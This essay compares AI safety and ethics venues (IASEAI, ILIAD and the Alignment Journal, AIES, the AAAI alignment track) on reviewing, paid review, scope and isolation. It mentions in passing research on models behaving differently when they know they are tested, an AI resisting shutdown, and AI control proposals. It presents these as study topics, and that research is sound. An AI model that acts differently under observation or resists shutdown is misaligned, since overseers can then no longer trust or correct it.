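IASEAI's audience is its clearest difference from the other new conferences. The 25 papers have about five authors each, which suggests roughly 300 authors for the whole volume. Even if all of them had come to Paris, they would have been fewer than half of the 800 attendees. IASEAI had about fourteen attendees per paper, while FAccT had fewer than three in 2025. Some of the other attendees at IASEAI had posters or workshop talks, but an author there probably spoke to many more people without a paper of their own than an author at FAccT did.

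In return, authors publish alongside work that argues for a cause. Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and their paper proposes an international agreement to prevent its "premature creation". Reviewers can check whether such an agreement would be enforceable, or whether inspectors could find hidden computer chips. But the case for the agreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which reviewers can't settle in the same way. If IASEAI recruits its reviewers mainly from its own members, many will already agree with Scher and colleagues about the danger.

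The large conferences also publish arguments about policy, but IASEAI itself issued demands to governments at its first meeting, which NeurIPS as a whole doesn't do. An official who reads a paper from IASEAI can't easily tell whether it reports a finding or supports the association's programme. Double-blind review helps with individual papers, including those by committee members such as Ya-Qin Zhang, who co-wrote one on testing self-driving cars.

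Young and colleagues worry that company money affects which questions researchers at FAccT ask. Money from a campaigning nonprofit like the Future of Life Institute could influence research at IASEAI in the opposite direction. The proceedings give little sign of this so far. They include papers on diabetic feet, recommender systems and the environmental claims of AI companies, which a conference set up to promote the institute's views would have little reason to publish.

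IASEAI has published only one volume, so authors who need a recognised publication take a risk by submitting there. Since ICLR's list of qualifying venues omits even FAccT, a researcher with papers only at IASEAI would presumably count as a newcomer at ICLR. This hardly matters to a lawyer or a policy analyst, but a doctoral student in machine learning has more reason to try NeurIPS first and present the result in Paris afterwards, as Micha did.

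## ILIAD and the Alignment Journal: a small conference that led to a journal

Much of the early research on AI alignment was never presented at a conference. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere posted it on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers debated it in the comments. Alignment is now a common subject at machine learning conferences, but the work presented there is mostly experimental, because researchers now have capable models to test. In 2024, some of the people still working on the theory began meeting in Berkeley at a conference called ILIAD. The Alignment Journal, which grew out of those meetings, opened to submissions in October 2026.

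### The complaint

In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 progress report, ILIAD's organisers wrote that they wanted their own venue because conceptual, abstract and long-term alignment research "still doesn't have a good home" in academic journals and conferences. Machine learning conferences publish plenty of alignment research, but they favour near-term problems that researchers can study by experiment. The organisers thought this preference was partly justified, since experiments on capable models had been very useful, even to theorists.

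Abram Demski's paper for the 2025 meeting, *Communication & Trust*, is a good example of what they wanted to publish. Demski asks when an agent following one theory of rational choice would want to rewrite itself to follow another. He answers with definitions and theorems, so the paper has no dataset or benchmark score. An ICML reviewer could accept every proof and still question the paper's relevance to machine learning.

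The organisers also described distrust between academics and alignment researchers. Some academics think alignment researchers ignore the existing literature and reinvent its ideas, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, too impressed by credentials and unwilling to face the hardest problems. The organisers saw "substantial truth" in many of these criticisms and hoped a shared venue would combine the strengths of both groups.

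In *An Alignment Journal* (April 2026), Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues found fault with all the alternatives. Traditional journals are slow, and their reviewers rarely know the alignment literature. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't formally publish them. Forum readers respond within hours, but only the most popular posts get close attention from experts.

Neither group of authors gave figures, such as how often the large conferences reject theoretical alignment papers, so the complaint rests on their experience. There are also counterexamples. In 2016, NeurIPS published a well-known theoretical paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about a machine that has to learn what a person wants while helping them. One of the first papers submitted to the Alignment Journal extends a theorem that appeared at ICML in 2025. Theorists can evidently get into the large conferences if their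 work is similar enough to machine learning. The complaint is more convincing for papers like Demski's, which are closer to philosophy and logic.

### Three summers in Berkeley

ILIAD first met from 28 August to 3 September 2024 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, with about 120 people. The next two meetings, at the same venue, were five days long and were named after other ancient epics. The organisers expected more than 100 people at ODYSSEY, on 25–29 August 2025 (*Announcing ILIAD2*), and 150 to 200 at AENEID, on 3–7 August 2026 (*Announcing*).

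All three were "unconferences", where participants propose and lead the sessions. The topics include agent foundations (the theory of what it means for something to pursue goals), scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are) and singular learning theory (a branch of mathematical statistics that some researchers use to study how neural networks learn). People from other fields come too. The physicist James Crutchfield was among the first to confirm for ODYSSEY.

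Tickets for ODYSSEY and AENEID were free, and the organisers offered help with travel costs, but people had to apply. The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) is also free, but much more open. According to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *Open calls for papers*, its organisers scheduled the third meeting for one day, 14 May 2026, at the Oxford Martin School. The two previous meetings had been outside Britain. The organisers, Oxford Martin's AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research, welcomed people from any background, with or without research experience. They accepted proposals until 1 May, 13 days before the meeting, which may be enough time to choose speakers but is hardly enough to check proofs.

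### Nine papers in eight months

ILIAD's organisers tried publishing papers from their first meeting. This was an enormous amount of work, as people had warned them. They took more than eight months to release nine workshop papers, and they called that delay "silly", especially for people who think very powerful AI may arrive soon. They decided that the next issue should take two months at most.

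They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. This guarantees enough reviewers, since each paper needs two reviews and brings in two, but many reviewers will know little about the paper's topic. If authors had been spread evenly over the six topics that the organisers list for ILIAD, a random reviewer would have shared a paper's topic about one time in six. The chance that neither of a paper's two reviewers shared its topic would have been (5/6)², or about 70%.

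The organisers were still satisfied with the experiment. They had mainly worried that too few people would submit, but enough did. They thought the papers were good overall, though they admitted they had struggled to apply a consistent standard.

For ODYSSEY, the organisers changed most of the procedure. They planned to choose reviewers by expertise and interest, post submissions publicly during review, and let anyone submit an unsolicited review. The proceedings stayed non-archival, but authors couldn't have the same paper under review at another journal at the same time. The organisers also tried not to compete with other venues. They told a reader that they would accept a paper only if its topic was worth studying and no other venue could review it substantially better. They therefore expected to reject almost all papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

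### Paying reviewers

For ODYSSEY the organisers offered reviewers money, for positive and negative reviews alike. Their estimate of the cost assumed 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300 each, plus $100 for a task described below:

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850.

Riedel and MacKinlay, the new journal's managing editors, want to pay considerably more. The table compares the ODYSSEY rates with a starting point that Riedel and colleagues proposed for the journal in April.

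| | ODYSSEY, 2025 | Proposal for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Useful review | $200 | $100 plus $20 per page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Double the above |
| Bonus for speed | None | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |
| Average cost per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

Under the proposal, a reviewer would earn

m × ($100 + $20p) + $100w + $300a,

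where p is the number of pages, w is the number of weeks saved, m is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and a is 1 for the reviewer who writes the abstract and 0 for the others. A sound review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would pay $600. An excellent one finished two weeks early would pay $1,200, or $1,500 with the abstract.

Riedel and colleagues defend these sums by comparing them with the cost of research. They estimate that a typical American paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so spending $3,000 on reviewing would add 1.5% to 6%. A small journal with donors can afford this, but a large conference probably couldn't. At that rate, NeurIPS would have spent about $65 million reviewing its 21,575 submissions in 2025.

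The ODYSSEY trial provides little evidence that the money helps. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors once the conference was over. Their promptness could have been due as much to the conference deadline as to the payments. By April 2026 the organisers hadn't paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of the scheme.

### An abstract by a reviewer

The extra $100 at ODYSSEY went to a reviewer who wrote a second abstract for each accepted paper, to appear beside the authors' own. The organisers suggested 150 to 500 words and asked for the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. They told reviewers to describe any faults specifically instead of calling something weak. The second abstract was meant to help readers decide whether to read the paper, since they normally learn only that it was accepted, even after months of reviewing.

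John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson's paper shows what this can add. They studied very wide neural networks with random weights, and asked when such a network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs. The answer depends on the activation function φ, a simple function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. With suitable settings, the outputs are nearly independent exactly when φ is nonlinear and

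E[φ(Z)] = 0,

where Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The common function max(0, Z) fails, because its average is about 0.4, but it passes if you subtract that average from it.

The authors' abstract connects this result to a conjecture about the limits of interpretability. The reviewer, who chose to stay anonymous, added that the theorem was a "fairly straightforward extension of known results", though still useful. An outsider could not have learned this from the paper's acceptance, and few authors would volunteer it. Daniel Herrmann warned readers of Demski's paper that its theorems rely on strong assumptions and that anyone hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

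Readers can already find such judgements in the public discussions at ICLR. Riedel and colleagues object that reviewers are less frank in public and that readers have to work through long arguments, including objections that the authors have since answered. They prefer to keep the discussion private and publish a summary.

Authors can ask for changes to the summary but can't rewrite it. If they and the editors can't agree on the wording, the authors' last resort is to withdraw the paper. An author who badly needs the publication might accept an unfair paragraph instead. The organisers had worried about such conflicts at ODYSSEY but saw very few. They published three of the abstracts as examples, presumably good ones.

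### Why a journal

There had been talk of an alignment journal since at least 2021, but there still wasn't one when ODYSSEY met. Since the organisers already had a conference, they could have built it up into something like SaTML. Riedel and colleagues gave four reasons for starting a journal instead:

- A journal can publish a paper as soon as it is ready, whereas an annual conference makes authors wait for the next deadline. This matters less in fields with several conferences a year, but alignment theory has no such choice.
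- Running a meeting takes a lot of work that does nothing to improve the reviewing.
- Conferences collect papers in batches partly so that the authors can review each other. The founders wanted many of their reviewers to come from neighbouring fields, so they had less use for this.
- Deadlines make people work faster but also more carelessly. The founders hoped to get speed from reviewers by paying them, and from authors by giving regular awards.

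Researchers in another part of machine learning independently reached a similar conclusion. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) publishes the papers of an annual conference and used to review them all at once. In October its editors began accepting submissions all year. They explained that when all papers are assigned at once, reviewers are chosen by "availability, not necessarily expertise", and that a common decision date leaves too little time for difficult cases. They had also lost experience each year when the programme chairs changed.

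But their authors will still present accepted papers at the next conference. The Alignment Journal has no such arrangement, although ILIAD helps run it and its founders say they could add a conference later. Its authors also can't count on the NeurIPS journal track, which in 2026 featured papers from only three other journals. The Alignment Journal would need a similar agreement with NeurIPS before its papers could appear in that track.

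### Who runs it and what it accepts

The founders announced the editorial board in September 2026. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, by consensus for now: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. They usually recruit another researcher to lead the review of each paper. Seven senior researchers advise them, including Paul Christiano, who originated reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI.

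The journal publishes research on the scientific foundations of "understanding, predicting, and steering" AI. A paper's main claim has to remain significant if you remove any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. A theorem, a precise conceptual argument, or a proof that some approach can't work would pass this test. Reviewers then consider whether the claims are correct, whether they give insight into intelligent systems, and whether the paper is the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. A paper doesn't have to be strictly new, so a good synthesis of existing work can qualify.

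Much of what other AI safety and ethics venues publish would fail these tests. Editors reject such papers without review, or are unlikely to consider them for the time being. Most have somewhere else to go:

| Work the journal turns away | Where authors could send it |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks and datasets | The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets |
| Tests of what models can or tend to do, without new theory | The same track, or FAccT |
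| Attacks and defences that don't engage with theory | SaTML |
| Position papers with little technical content | SaTML |
| Governance, ethics and social effects | FAccT or IASEAI |
| Interpretability findings without a formal claim | ICML's workshop on mechanistic interpretability |

The editors may find some cases hard to decide, such as a test of whether a language model behaves better when given signs that someone is watching. They decline tests of a model's tendencies that come without a theoretical or conceptual advance, but they especially welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems". The authors would probably have to explain what their result implies for models other than the ones they tested.

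Unlike the ILIAD proceedings, the journal is archival. Its editors follow a policy of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and consider papers that have already appeared at a conference if the authors have extended them substantially. New theorems or a new area of application may be enough, but adding proofs omitted from the conference version is not. A theorist could therefore publish a short paper at ICML and then a deeper version in the journal. Starting with the journal would be riskier, since ICML refuses papers substantially similar to published ones.

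Every submission must already be available as a preprint under its authors' names. The founders consider it hopeless to hide authors' identities now that most papers circulate as preprints and language models can help guess who wrote them. This policy differs from that of SaTML and the large conferences, where authors submit anonymously, and it may favour well-known authors. Reviewers stay anonymous until the journal accepts a paper, and then it publishes their names by default. Authors and reviewers may use AI as much as they like, but they remain responsible for what they submit.

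### The first submissions

*The Alignment Journal* started by inviting selected authors. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could now submit. Earlier that year, the founders had said that submissions would start in April at the earliest. They hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission.

On the day of the announcement, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Two of the papers had no reviewers, so visitors to the website could nominate themselves as reviewers. It is therefore too early to judge the journal's quality or count its citations.

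The four papers do show what kind of work it attracts. One is about using AI systems to approve the actions of another AI when none of them fully shares a person's aims. Let U be the person's gain from a proposed action, compared with a safe default, and let u₁ to uₙ be the gains of n AI reviewers by their own standards. Each reviewer approves only what benefits itself. If all of them must approve, the person can't expect to lose by the action as long as

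U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + r,

where no weight w is negative and r is never negative for any action the AI could propose. For example, suppose a person cares equally about speed and safety. One AI reviewer cares only about speed and another only about safety. Neither is aligned with the person, but an action that both approve can't make the person worse off. With two reviewers of each kind, the person could even ignore one objection, because the remaining three would still include both kinds. The authors prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and they also test the idea on existing models.

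Two of the others are also theoretical. One is about when training an AI on an imperfect stand-in for human values leads to catastrophe. The other is the extension of the ICML theorem that any sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its surroundings. The fourth paper reviews more than twenty proposals for controlling superintelligent AI and emphasizes their limitations. The editors reject surveys that lack synthesis, so this paper will test how much they expect.

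### Doubts about the plan

Riedel and colleagues raised most of the objections to paid review themselves. They worried that academics might see it as a way for researchers to "pocket philanthropic money", that editors might favour their friends, and that reviewers might argue over whether their work counted as excellent. They also suggested that authors could help rate the reviews, which would give reviewers a reason to be kind. At ODYSSEY only the editor decided, which seems safer.

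Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories mostly can't accept payment, and neither can foreign graduate students on education visas. The journal plans to let them give the money to a charity of their choice, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive. In a small field, these restrictions could rule out many of the best-qualified reviewers.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donations, funded the journal's first year, with more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The founders wrote that their funders would "naturally influence" how the journal develops. This matters less than it would for a journal about policy, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who paid for the reviewing. But donors could still affect which subjects the journal covers, and a reader would not notice that from the papers.

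Company money could raise the same problem. When a reader asked about possible support from AI companies, one of the team replied that the journal would at least need disclosures and rules on conflicts of interest, and would prefer a broad range of donors. Companies could also have some influence through the salaries they pay, as critics have pointed out about FAccT. At least four of the journal's fifteen editors and advisers work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. As of April, the founders hadn't settled their policy on conflicts of interest.

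The journal's narrow scope is the most serious limit on its reach. The organisers say that most alignment research is now experimental, and the people who do it have little reason to follow a journal that would reject much of their work. One reader thought "theoretical AI safety" would be a more accurate name for the subject. The founders wanted a narrow scope at first because they can only review subjects their editors know well. They were also wary of speculative philosophy because they feared that seeming even slightly unrigorous would harm a new journal.

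Another reader said the first announcement, with phrases such as "credibly status-accruing", seemed written for LessWrong users and might put off other academics. The founders replied that this was how they talked, and promised to write more conventionally.

The Alignment Journal has a better chance of reaching researchers outside the field through peer review. Its team is building a tool that uses language models to suggest suitable reviewers in other fields, including people whom no alignment researcher knows or cites. A statistician or physicist who agrees to review will have to read at least one alignment paper closely. The journal publishes most reviewers' names once it accepts a paper, so anyone will be able to count how many of the named reviewers come from outside the field.

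## Keeping a parent conference: AIES and the AAAI alignment track

A group that wants its own reviewers can get them without leaving a larger conference altogether. AAAI offers two examples. AIES, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which AAAI and ACM have sponsored since 2018, covers many of the same topics as FAccT but started out attached to AAAI's conference. The AAAI conference itself has also had a special track on AI alignment since 2025.

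### How AIES came to meet alone

For its first three years, AIES met in the same city as AAAI's main conference and at about the same time. In 2021 it met online in May, three months after AAAI's online meeting, and it has chosen its own dates since. The figures for papers and reviewers come from AIES's *The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (2025).

| Year | Place | With AAAI? | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted | Programme committee |
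|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New Orleans | Yes | 162 | 61 | 38% | 44 |
| 2019 | Honolulu | Yes | 220 | 70 | 32% | 88 |
| 2020 | New York | Yes | 211 | 71 | 34% | 80 |
| 2021 | Online | No | 278 | 106 | 38% | 93 |
| 2022 | Oxford | No | 235 | 79 | 34% | 163 |
| 2023 | Montreal | No | 237 | 68 | 29% | 139 |
| 2024 | San Jose | No | 468 | 150 | 32% | 219 |
| 2025 | Madrid | No | 748 | 238 | 32% | 690 |

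(The programme chairs also give a figure of 57 papers for 2018, so the first row may be slightly off.)

The AIES organisers don't seem to have explained why it separated from AAAI. The 2025 programme chairs wrote that a small gathering beside AAAI had grown into a "selective, full-fledged, independent conference", but submissions for its last meeting with AAAI had fallen by nine from the year before, to 211. The pandemic may have mattered more than growth, since two online conferences gain little from being held together.

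AIES continued to attract authors after leaving AAAI. Submissions rose by about a third in 2021, perhaps partly because fifteen months had passed since the previous meeting. They then fell back to about 235 for two years, slightly more than before the separation. Submissions nearly doubled in 2024 and rose by another 60% in 2025. By then chatbots had drawn many more researchers to the social effects of AI, so AIES would probably have grown even if it had stayed with AAAI. In 2025 it accepted 20 more papers than FAccT, from slightly fewer submissions.

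It is harder to tell whether the mix of authors changed. Nobody seems to have counted them by field before and after 2021, and Birhane and colleagues' study of FAccT and AIES papers stops that year. Machine learning researchers do still publish at AIES. Michael Kearns and James Zou, for example, co-wrote a 2025 paper on making language models treat groups more fairly when they work with tables of data. But a few examples can't show whether AIES lost the AI researchers who used to attend because they were already in town for AAAI.

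There seems to be no official count of submissions for 2026, so the acceptance rate is unknown. AAAI (2026) published the proceedings in four issues on 11 October, the day before the meeting opened in Malmö, Sweden. They contain more than 200 papers, so the conference was still far larger than in 2024.

### Reviewers and rules at AIES

AIES enlarged its programme committee faster than its submissions grew. If every paper got three reviews, the average member would have reviewed about six papers in 2024 and just over three in 2025. At FAccT, by contrast, reviewers became scarcer as submissions increased.

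The organisers look for reviewers well outside AAAI. *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*, a message to a mailing list of internet researchers, opens with the question "Who decides what counts as progress in AI, Ethics, and Society?" and asks people to nominate themselves or a colleague. An open call like this can bring in sociologists whom no computer scientist on the committee would have thought of, but the organisers then have the extra work of judging whether volunteers from unfamiliar fields are qualified.

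Each year the organisers also choose programme chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy. AIES's 2026 call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, set a deadline of 21 May for papers of up to ten pages, and the chairs promised decisions by 16 July. Authors and reviewers are anonymous to each other.

AIES has a non-archival option much like FAccT's, and reviews these papers in the same way as others. The one-page abstract in the proceedings must include a link to the full paper that works for at least two years. Someone whose paper is already under review at a journal can submit it to AIES only through this option.

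Few authors seem to use the one-page abstract option. AAAI (2024) lists one near the start of the proceedings, by Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson, who asked 9,000 people whether they preferred decisions by algorithms or by humans. In 2026, none of the first 20 papers in the first issue or the first 20 in the fourth is a one-page abstract. That doesn't prove abstracts are rarer at AIES than at FAccT, where they made up about one paper in twenty in 2025. At that rate, a random set of 40 AIES papers would contain no abstracts about 13% of the time.

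AIES can also set stricter rules than its parent. AAAI lets authors use language models "judiciously" in preparing a paper, while AIES prohibits model-generated text unless it is part of the experiment. AIES does allow authors to use a model to polish their own writing.

### What AIES makes room for

Law and social science take up much of the AIES 2026 programme. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists keynotes by Sandra Wachter on threats to human rights protection and Stefan Larsson on AI in the Nordic public sector. Irina Shklovski spoke about the limits of responsible AI, and Tadayoshi Kohno about what AI ethics can learn from 25 years of computer security. A panel discussed AI governance as geopolitics. One of the six paper sessions was on law, regulation and accountability, and others covered work and education, health care, and human vulnerability.

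AIES also accepts papers on alignment. Its call for papers lists "control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems", a topic that would not fit FAccT's strategic plan if the systems were hypothetical. But no session in Malmö was devoted to alignment. Researchers known for work on AI safety mostly contributed papers about institutions to the proceedings. For example, Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan wrote about AI agents flooding government services. Lily Stelling, David Krueger and colleagues interviewed experts about the limits of governing AI through evaluations.

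AIES has itself become a parent conference. It hosted a workshop on AI in medicine the day after its 2026 meeting. AlgoSoc's *Converging Perspectives on Health AI* invited papers for the workshop that were based on real clinical settings.

### The alignment track at AAAI

AAAI introduced the alignment track at its 2025 conference in Philadelphia. In the *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, the organisers said they wanted academics to see alignment problems as fundamental questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems better at their tasks. The founders of the Alignment Journal complained similarly about how other researchers regarded their subject, but the track's organisers tried to change this from inside a general conference.

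AAAI repeated the track, with the same aim and topics, for its January 2026 meeting in Singapore (AAAI, 2025). It is continuing the track for its February 2027 meeting in Montreal (AAAI, 2026).

Reviewers judge papers in the track by their own criteria. In the first two years there were four:

- Does the paper address a problem that is central to making AI safe, secure and aligned with human values?
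- Does it engage with earlier research on alignment?
- Does it offer a new method or a new analysis?
- Is the evaluation good enough to show that the approach helps to achieve or understand alignment?

For 2027 the organisers added a fifth, on whether the paper contributes a rigorous measurement, dataset, benchmark or tool that others can build on.

The first criterion makes the most difference. The organisers of AAAI's *Main Technical Track* ask whether a paper is relevant to the AAAI community, and say they prefer work of interest "beyond a single sub-area of AI". A good paper that only alignment researchers care about is at a disadvantage there. In the alignment track, an interest in alignment is assumed. Authors have to decide which track's criteria suit their paper before they submit, because AAAI doesn't transfer papers between the two.

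For the 2027 conference, full papers for the main track were due on 28 July and papers for the alignment track on 21 August. Between those dates, an author could withdraw a paper from the main track and submit it to the alignment track instead. AAAI didn't announce its first rejections from the main track until late September, too late to switch.

### Who reviews for the track

AAAI explains less about the track's reviewers than about its criteria. The 2026 track had its own senior committee members, including one from Lancaster University, according to the university's *Fourty-Seventh AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26)*. For 2027, AAAI requires all qualified authors to be available to review. Authors label their papers with any of 22 keywords, such as "Scalable Oversight" or "Evaluation Validity", which should make it easier to find a reviewer who knows the subject. But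 AAAI doesn't state how many of the track's reviewers work on alignment, and a specialist in planning or computer vision could presumably be assigned some of the papers.

The track's chairs have mostly been academics. The five chairs in 2025 included Yoshua Bengio and two researchers from Anthropic, Cem Anil and Joe Benton. None of the three chairs in 2026 or the two for 2027 is from a company. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT has been a chair every year. He is also a senior editor of the Alignment Journal and co-wrote an AIES 2026 paper on personalising AI to suit "the better you". So at least one leading alignment researcher sees no need to choose between a track, a journal and a separate conference.

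### How many papers it publishes

AAAI doesn't seem to have released the number of papers submitted to its alignment track. AAAI (2025) published the first year's accepted papers as a separate 586-page issue, one of 28 in that year's proceedings. If the papers averaged eight or nine pages, about the length AAAI allows, the track accepted between 65 and 73. It was much smaller than AIES, which accepted 150 papers in 2024 and 238 in 2025.

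Without a count of submissions, nobody outside AAAI can tell whether the track is easier or harder to get into than the main conference. If it accepted a much larger share of papers, AI researchers might treat an acceptance there as second-rate, which would undermine the track's stated aim of putting alignment on the same level as other areas of AI. A separate track also puts its papers in their own issue, where someone reading about reinforcement learning or robotics is less likely to come across them.

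### The same paper at each venue

The choice between the track and AIES depends a good deal on what the author has written. Some of the differences are practical.

| | Alignment track, AAAI 2027 | AIES 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 pages, plus up to 2 of references | 10 pages, plus references |
| Time from deadline to decision | 14 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Period for replying to reviews | One week | None in the timetable |
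| Option to publish only an abstract | None in the call | Yes |
| On ICLR's list of qualifying venues | AAAI is | No |

The 2027 AAAI track is an almost perfect fit for the three researchers discussed earlier, who have a test for whether a language model behaves better when it has reason to think someone is watching. The track's call for papers includes the question of what happens to a measurement "when systems recognize that they are being tested". Reviewers would want to know how the test compares with earlier ones and whether it measures what the researchers think it does. If AAAI accepts the paper, it will appear in the proceedings of a conference that every AI researcher knows, and the researchers will presumably no longer be subject to ICLR's limit on newcomers.

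At AIES, the same authors would find it harder to explain why the result matters. The 2026 organisers especially wanted work about real deployments and institutions, so the authors might have to add a discussion of regulators who rely on such tests. They would reach lawyers and social scientists who could point out that companies also behave differently during an inspection, but they would meet fewer people who build language models.

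The dates allow them to try AIES first. They would get its decision on 16 July 2026, five weeks before the AAAI track's deadline. If they tried the AAAI track first, they would have to wait from its decision on 30 November until the next AIES deadline, probably in the spring.

Suppose a law professor writes about who should compensate people harmed by an AI agent. The AAAI track lists governance among its topics and invites work on institutional accountability, so the paper is within its scope. But seven pages is short for a legal argument, and the reviewers' criteria fit experiments better. One criterion requires work to be evaluated to "prove its utility", and it isn't obvious how a lawyer would do this for an argument about liability. The governance topic has also become more technical. In 2025 the organisers asked how to put policies and regulations in place. For 2027 they also ask what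 "technical analysis and tooling" would support governance, including evaluations, audits and access controls.

AIES is the better choice for the law professor. It has a chair from law or policy and a session on regulation, and its abstract-only option lets the professor still publish the full article in a law journal. The professor would give up the chance to persuade AI researchers at AAAI, though probably few of them would have come to hear about liability.

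Authors would have to compete for attention at either conference. AIES 2025 held its seven paper sessions and four discussion sessions one after another, so anyone could attend all of them. If each session had four papers, as the first four did, 44 of the 238 papers got a talk and the rest got only a poster. The chairs insisted that neither format was more prestigious. An alignment paper at AAAI has many more potential readers, but they don't have to attend the alignment sessions. Neither conference seems to publish figures on who attends which session.

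### If AAAI lost interest

AAAI could end the alignment track by not announcing it for the following year. It has dropped special tracks before. The alignment track seems to have replaced one on safe, robust and responsible AI (SRRAI). The 2025 call still used "SRRAI" in its limit on how many papers one person could submit, and by 2026 the organisers had corrected this to "AIA", for AI alignment. The replacement was partly a change of name, but it shows how easily AAAI can change what a track covers.

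Losing the track would do little harm to papers already published, because they are in AAAI's proceedings. Researchers could still submit new papers to the main track, where they would again have to interest reviewers from other areas. The track's chairs would have no conference to continue, since AAAI provides the submission system, the rooms and the publisher. They could propose a workshop or start a separate conference, but they would have to build nearly everything from scratch.

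AIES would be in a much better position, although it is less independent than its chairs' description suggests. AAAI handles registration, publishes the proceedings and helps pay for the student programme. It calls AIES one of its "flagship conferences", and in 2025 the general chairs thanked its staff for "much of the heavy lifting". If AAAI withdrew, the organisers would need to replace several years of administrative experience at short notice.

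But they would still have a name, a website, hundreds of reviewers and a meeting that doesn't depend on AAAI's dates. ACM also sponsors them, and it published the proceedings until AAAI took over with the 2024 meeting, the first that links to AAAI in the archive menu of AIES's *Keynote Speakers*. ACM already publishes FAccT's papers and could presumably publish AIES's again. Outside sponsors provide some money too. In AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities*, the 2026 organisers asked each sponsor for between $5,000 and $30,000 to keep fees low and help students attend. Without AAAI, the conference might become more expensive or more dependent on companies, but it could probably survive.

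## Do separate venues isolate researchers? The arguments and the measurements

Safety researchers argued about whether to start their own venue years before IASEAI or the Alignment Journal existed. Some thought it would help other scientists take the subject seriously, and others thought it would leave safety researchers talking only to each other. Several studies have since measured how far apart the research communities are, but they give little evidence on whether separate venues are the cause.

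### The case for a journal in 2021

*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, described two problems. Reviewers at a conference like NeurIPS would probably give useful comments, but they wouldn't focus on whether a paper helped with alignment. Good papers were also scattered, so most people found new work by following particular researchers and could easily miss ideas from others.

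The post named two works that were hard to place. *Logical Induction* is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* is about when training might produce a system with aims of its own.

The editors of the proposed journal would have been one person from each big lab and perhaps some independent researchers. Authors would have had to explain how their work helped to align AI, and describe in a separate document any dangers of publishing it. The journal would have published the reviews with the reviewers' names, since people in such a small field could guess who wrote them anyway.

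Someone later proposed that a charitable funder should pay for a safety journal, and gave another reason: academics could work on safety directly, without shoehorning it into some other subject. Suppose a researcher wants to know when an AI system would resist being switched off. To get the paper into ICML, they might present the question as a reinforcement learning problem, test the method on a standard benchmark and mention shutdown only in the last paragraph. Reviewers who worked on safety would want the paper to begin with the shutdown question.

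### What the critics said

Several readers of the 2021 post thought a journal was a bad idea, at least for now. One pointed to an existing journal on artificial general intelligence that had published some safety research, and had heard safety researchers describe it as somewhere to send work that couldn't get into "a real conference".

Another reader argued that a venue mainly exists to certify good work, so a journal without prestige would achieve little and might attract ridicule. The large conferences were also becoming more welcoming. They had added keywords for safety, and about ten safety papers had appeared in leading venues in the previous year. Their authors would review under the same keywords the next year, which would make it easier for others to get safety papers accepted. By this argument, each author who moved to a safety journal would leave NeurIPS with one fewer sympathetic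 reviewer.

The same reader would have supported a journal once most of these conditions held:

- Safety researchers were publishing three to ten times as many papers a year as researchers on causal inference did in 2021.
- About six well-established professors wanted to edit it.
- Top venues were turning away more than 20 great papers a year. The reader put the number at about two in 2021.
- There was more than a 20% chance that someone else would start a worse journal within three years.

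The field has grown a great deal since then, and the Alignment Journal has found eight senior editors. But nobody seems to have counted how many great papers get rejected, and that number matters most for deciding whether a separate venue is necessary.

A third reader warned that a journal could further isolate safety researchers from mainstream AI and make academic careers harder for them. The post's author replied that the journal could take extended versions of conference papers, as the Alignment Journal now does. The later funding proposal listed isolation among its drawbacks, and one person who replied thought this drawback alone was enough to reject the proposal.

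Another, more unusual objection was that a prestigious journal would always be publishing research on subjects that people worried about catastrophic risks had just stopped working on. These researchers often choose a subject because academics neglect it, and once it becomes respectable, they and their funders tend to move on to another neglected one.

### Meeting without publishing

One answer to the funding proposal was that researchers could hold a non-archival safety conference and still submit the same work to NeurIPS.

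A non-archival venue works well for a paper that NeurIPS would accept, such as the one Evi Micha presented at the first IASEAI conference. It helps much less with a paper like Abram Demski's on theories of rational choice, which ICML might well reject, even though such papers most need a separate venue.

A second meeting also takes researchers' time and money, and a doctoral student who can afford one trip a year still has to choose between the two. The person who suggested the idea admitted that fewer people outside AI safety might read the papers. Even so, if separate venues do isolate researchers, a non-archival meeting does the least harm.

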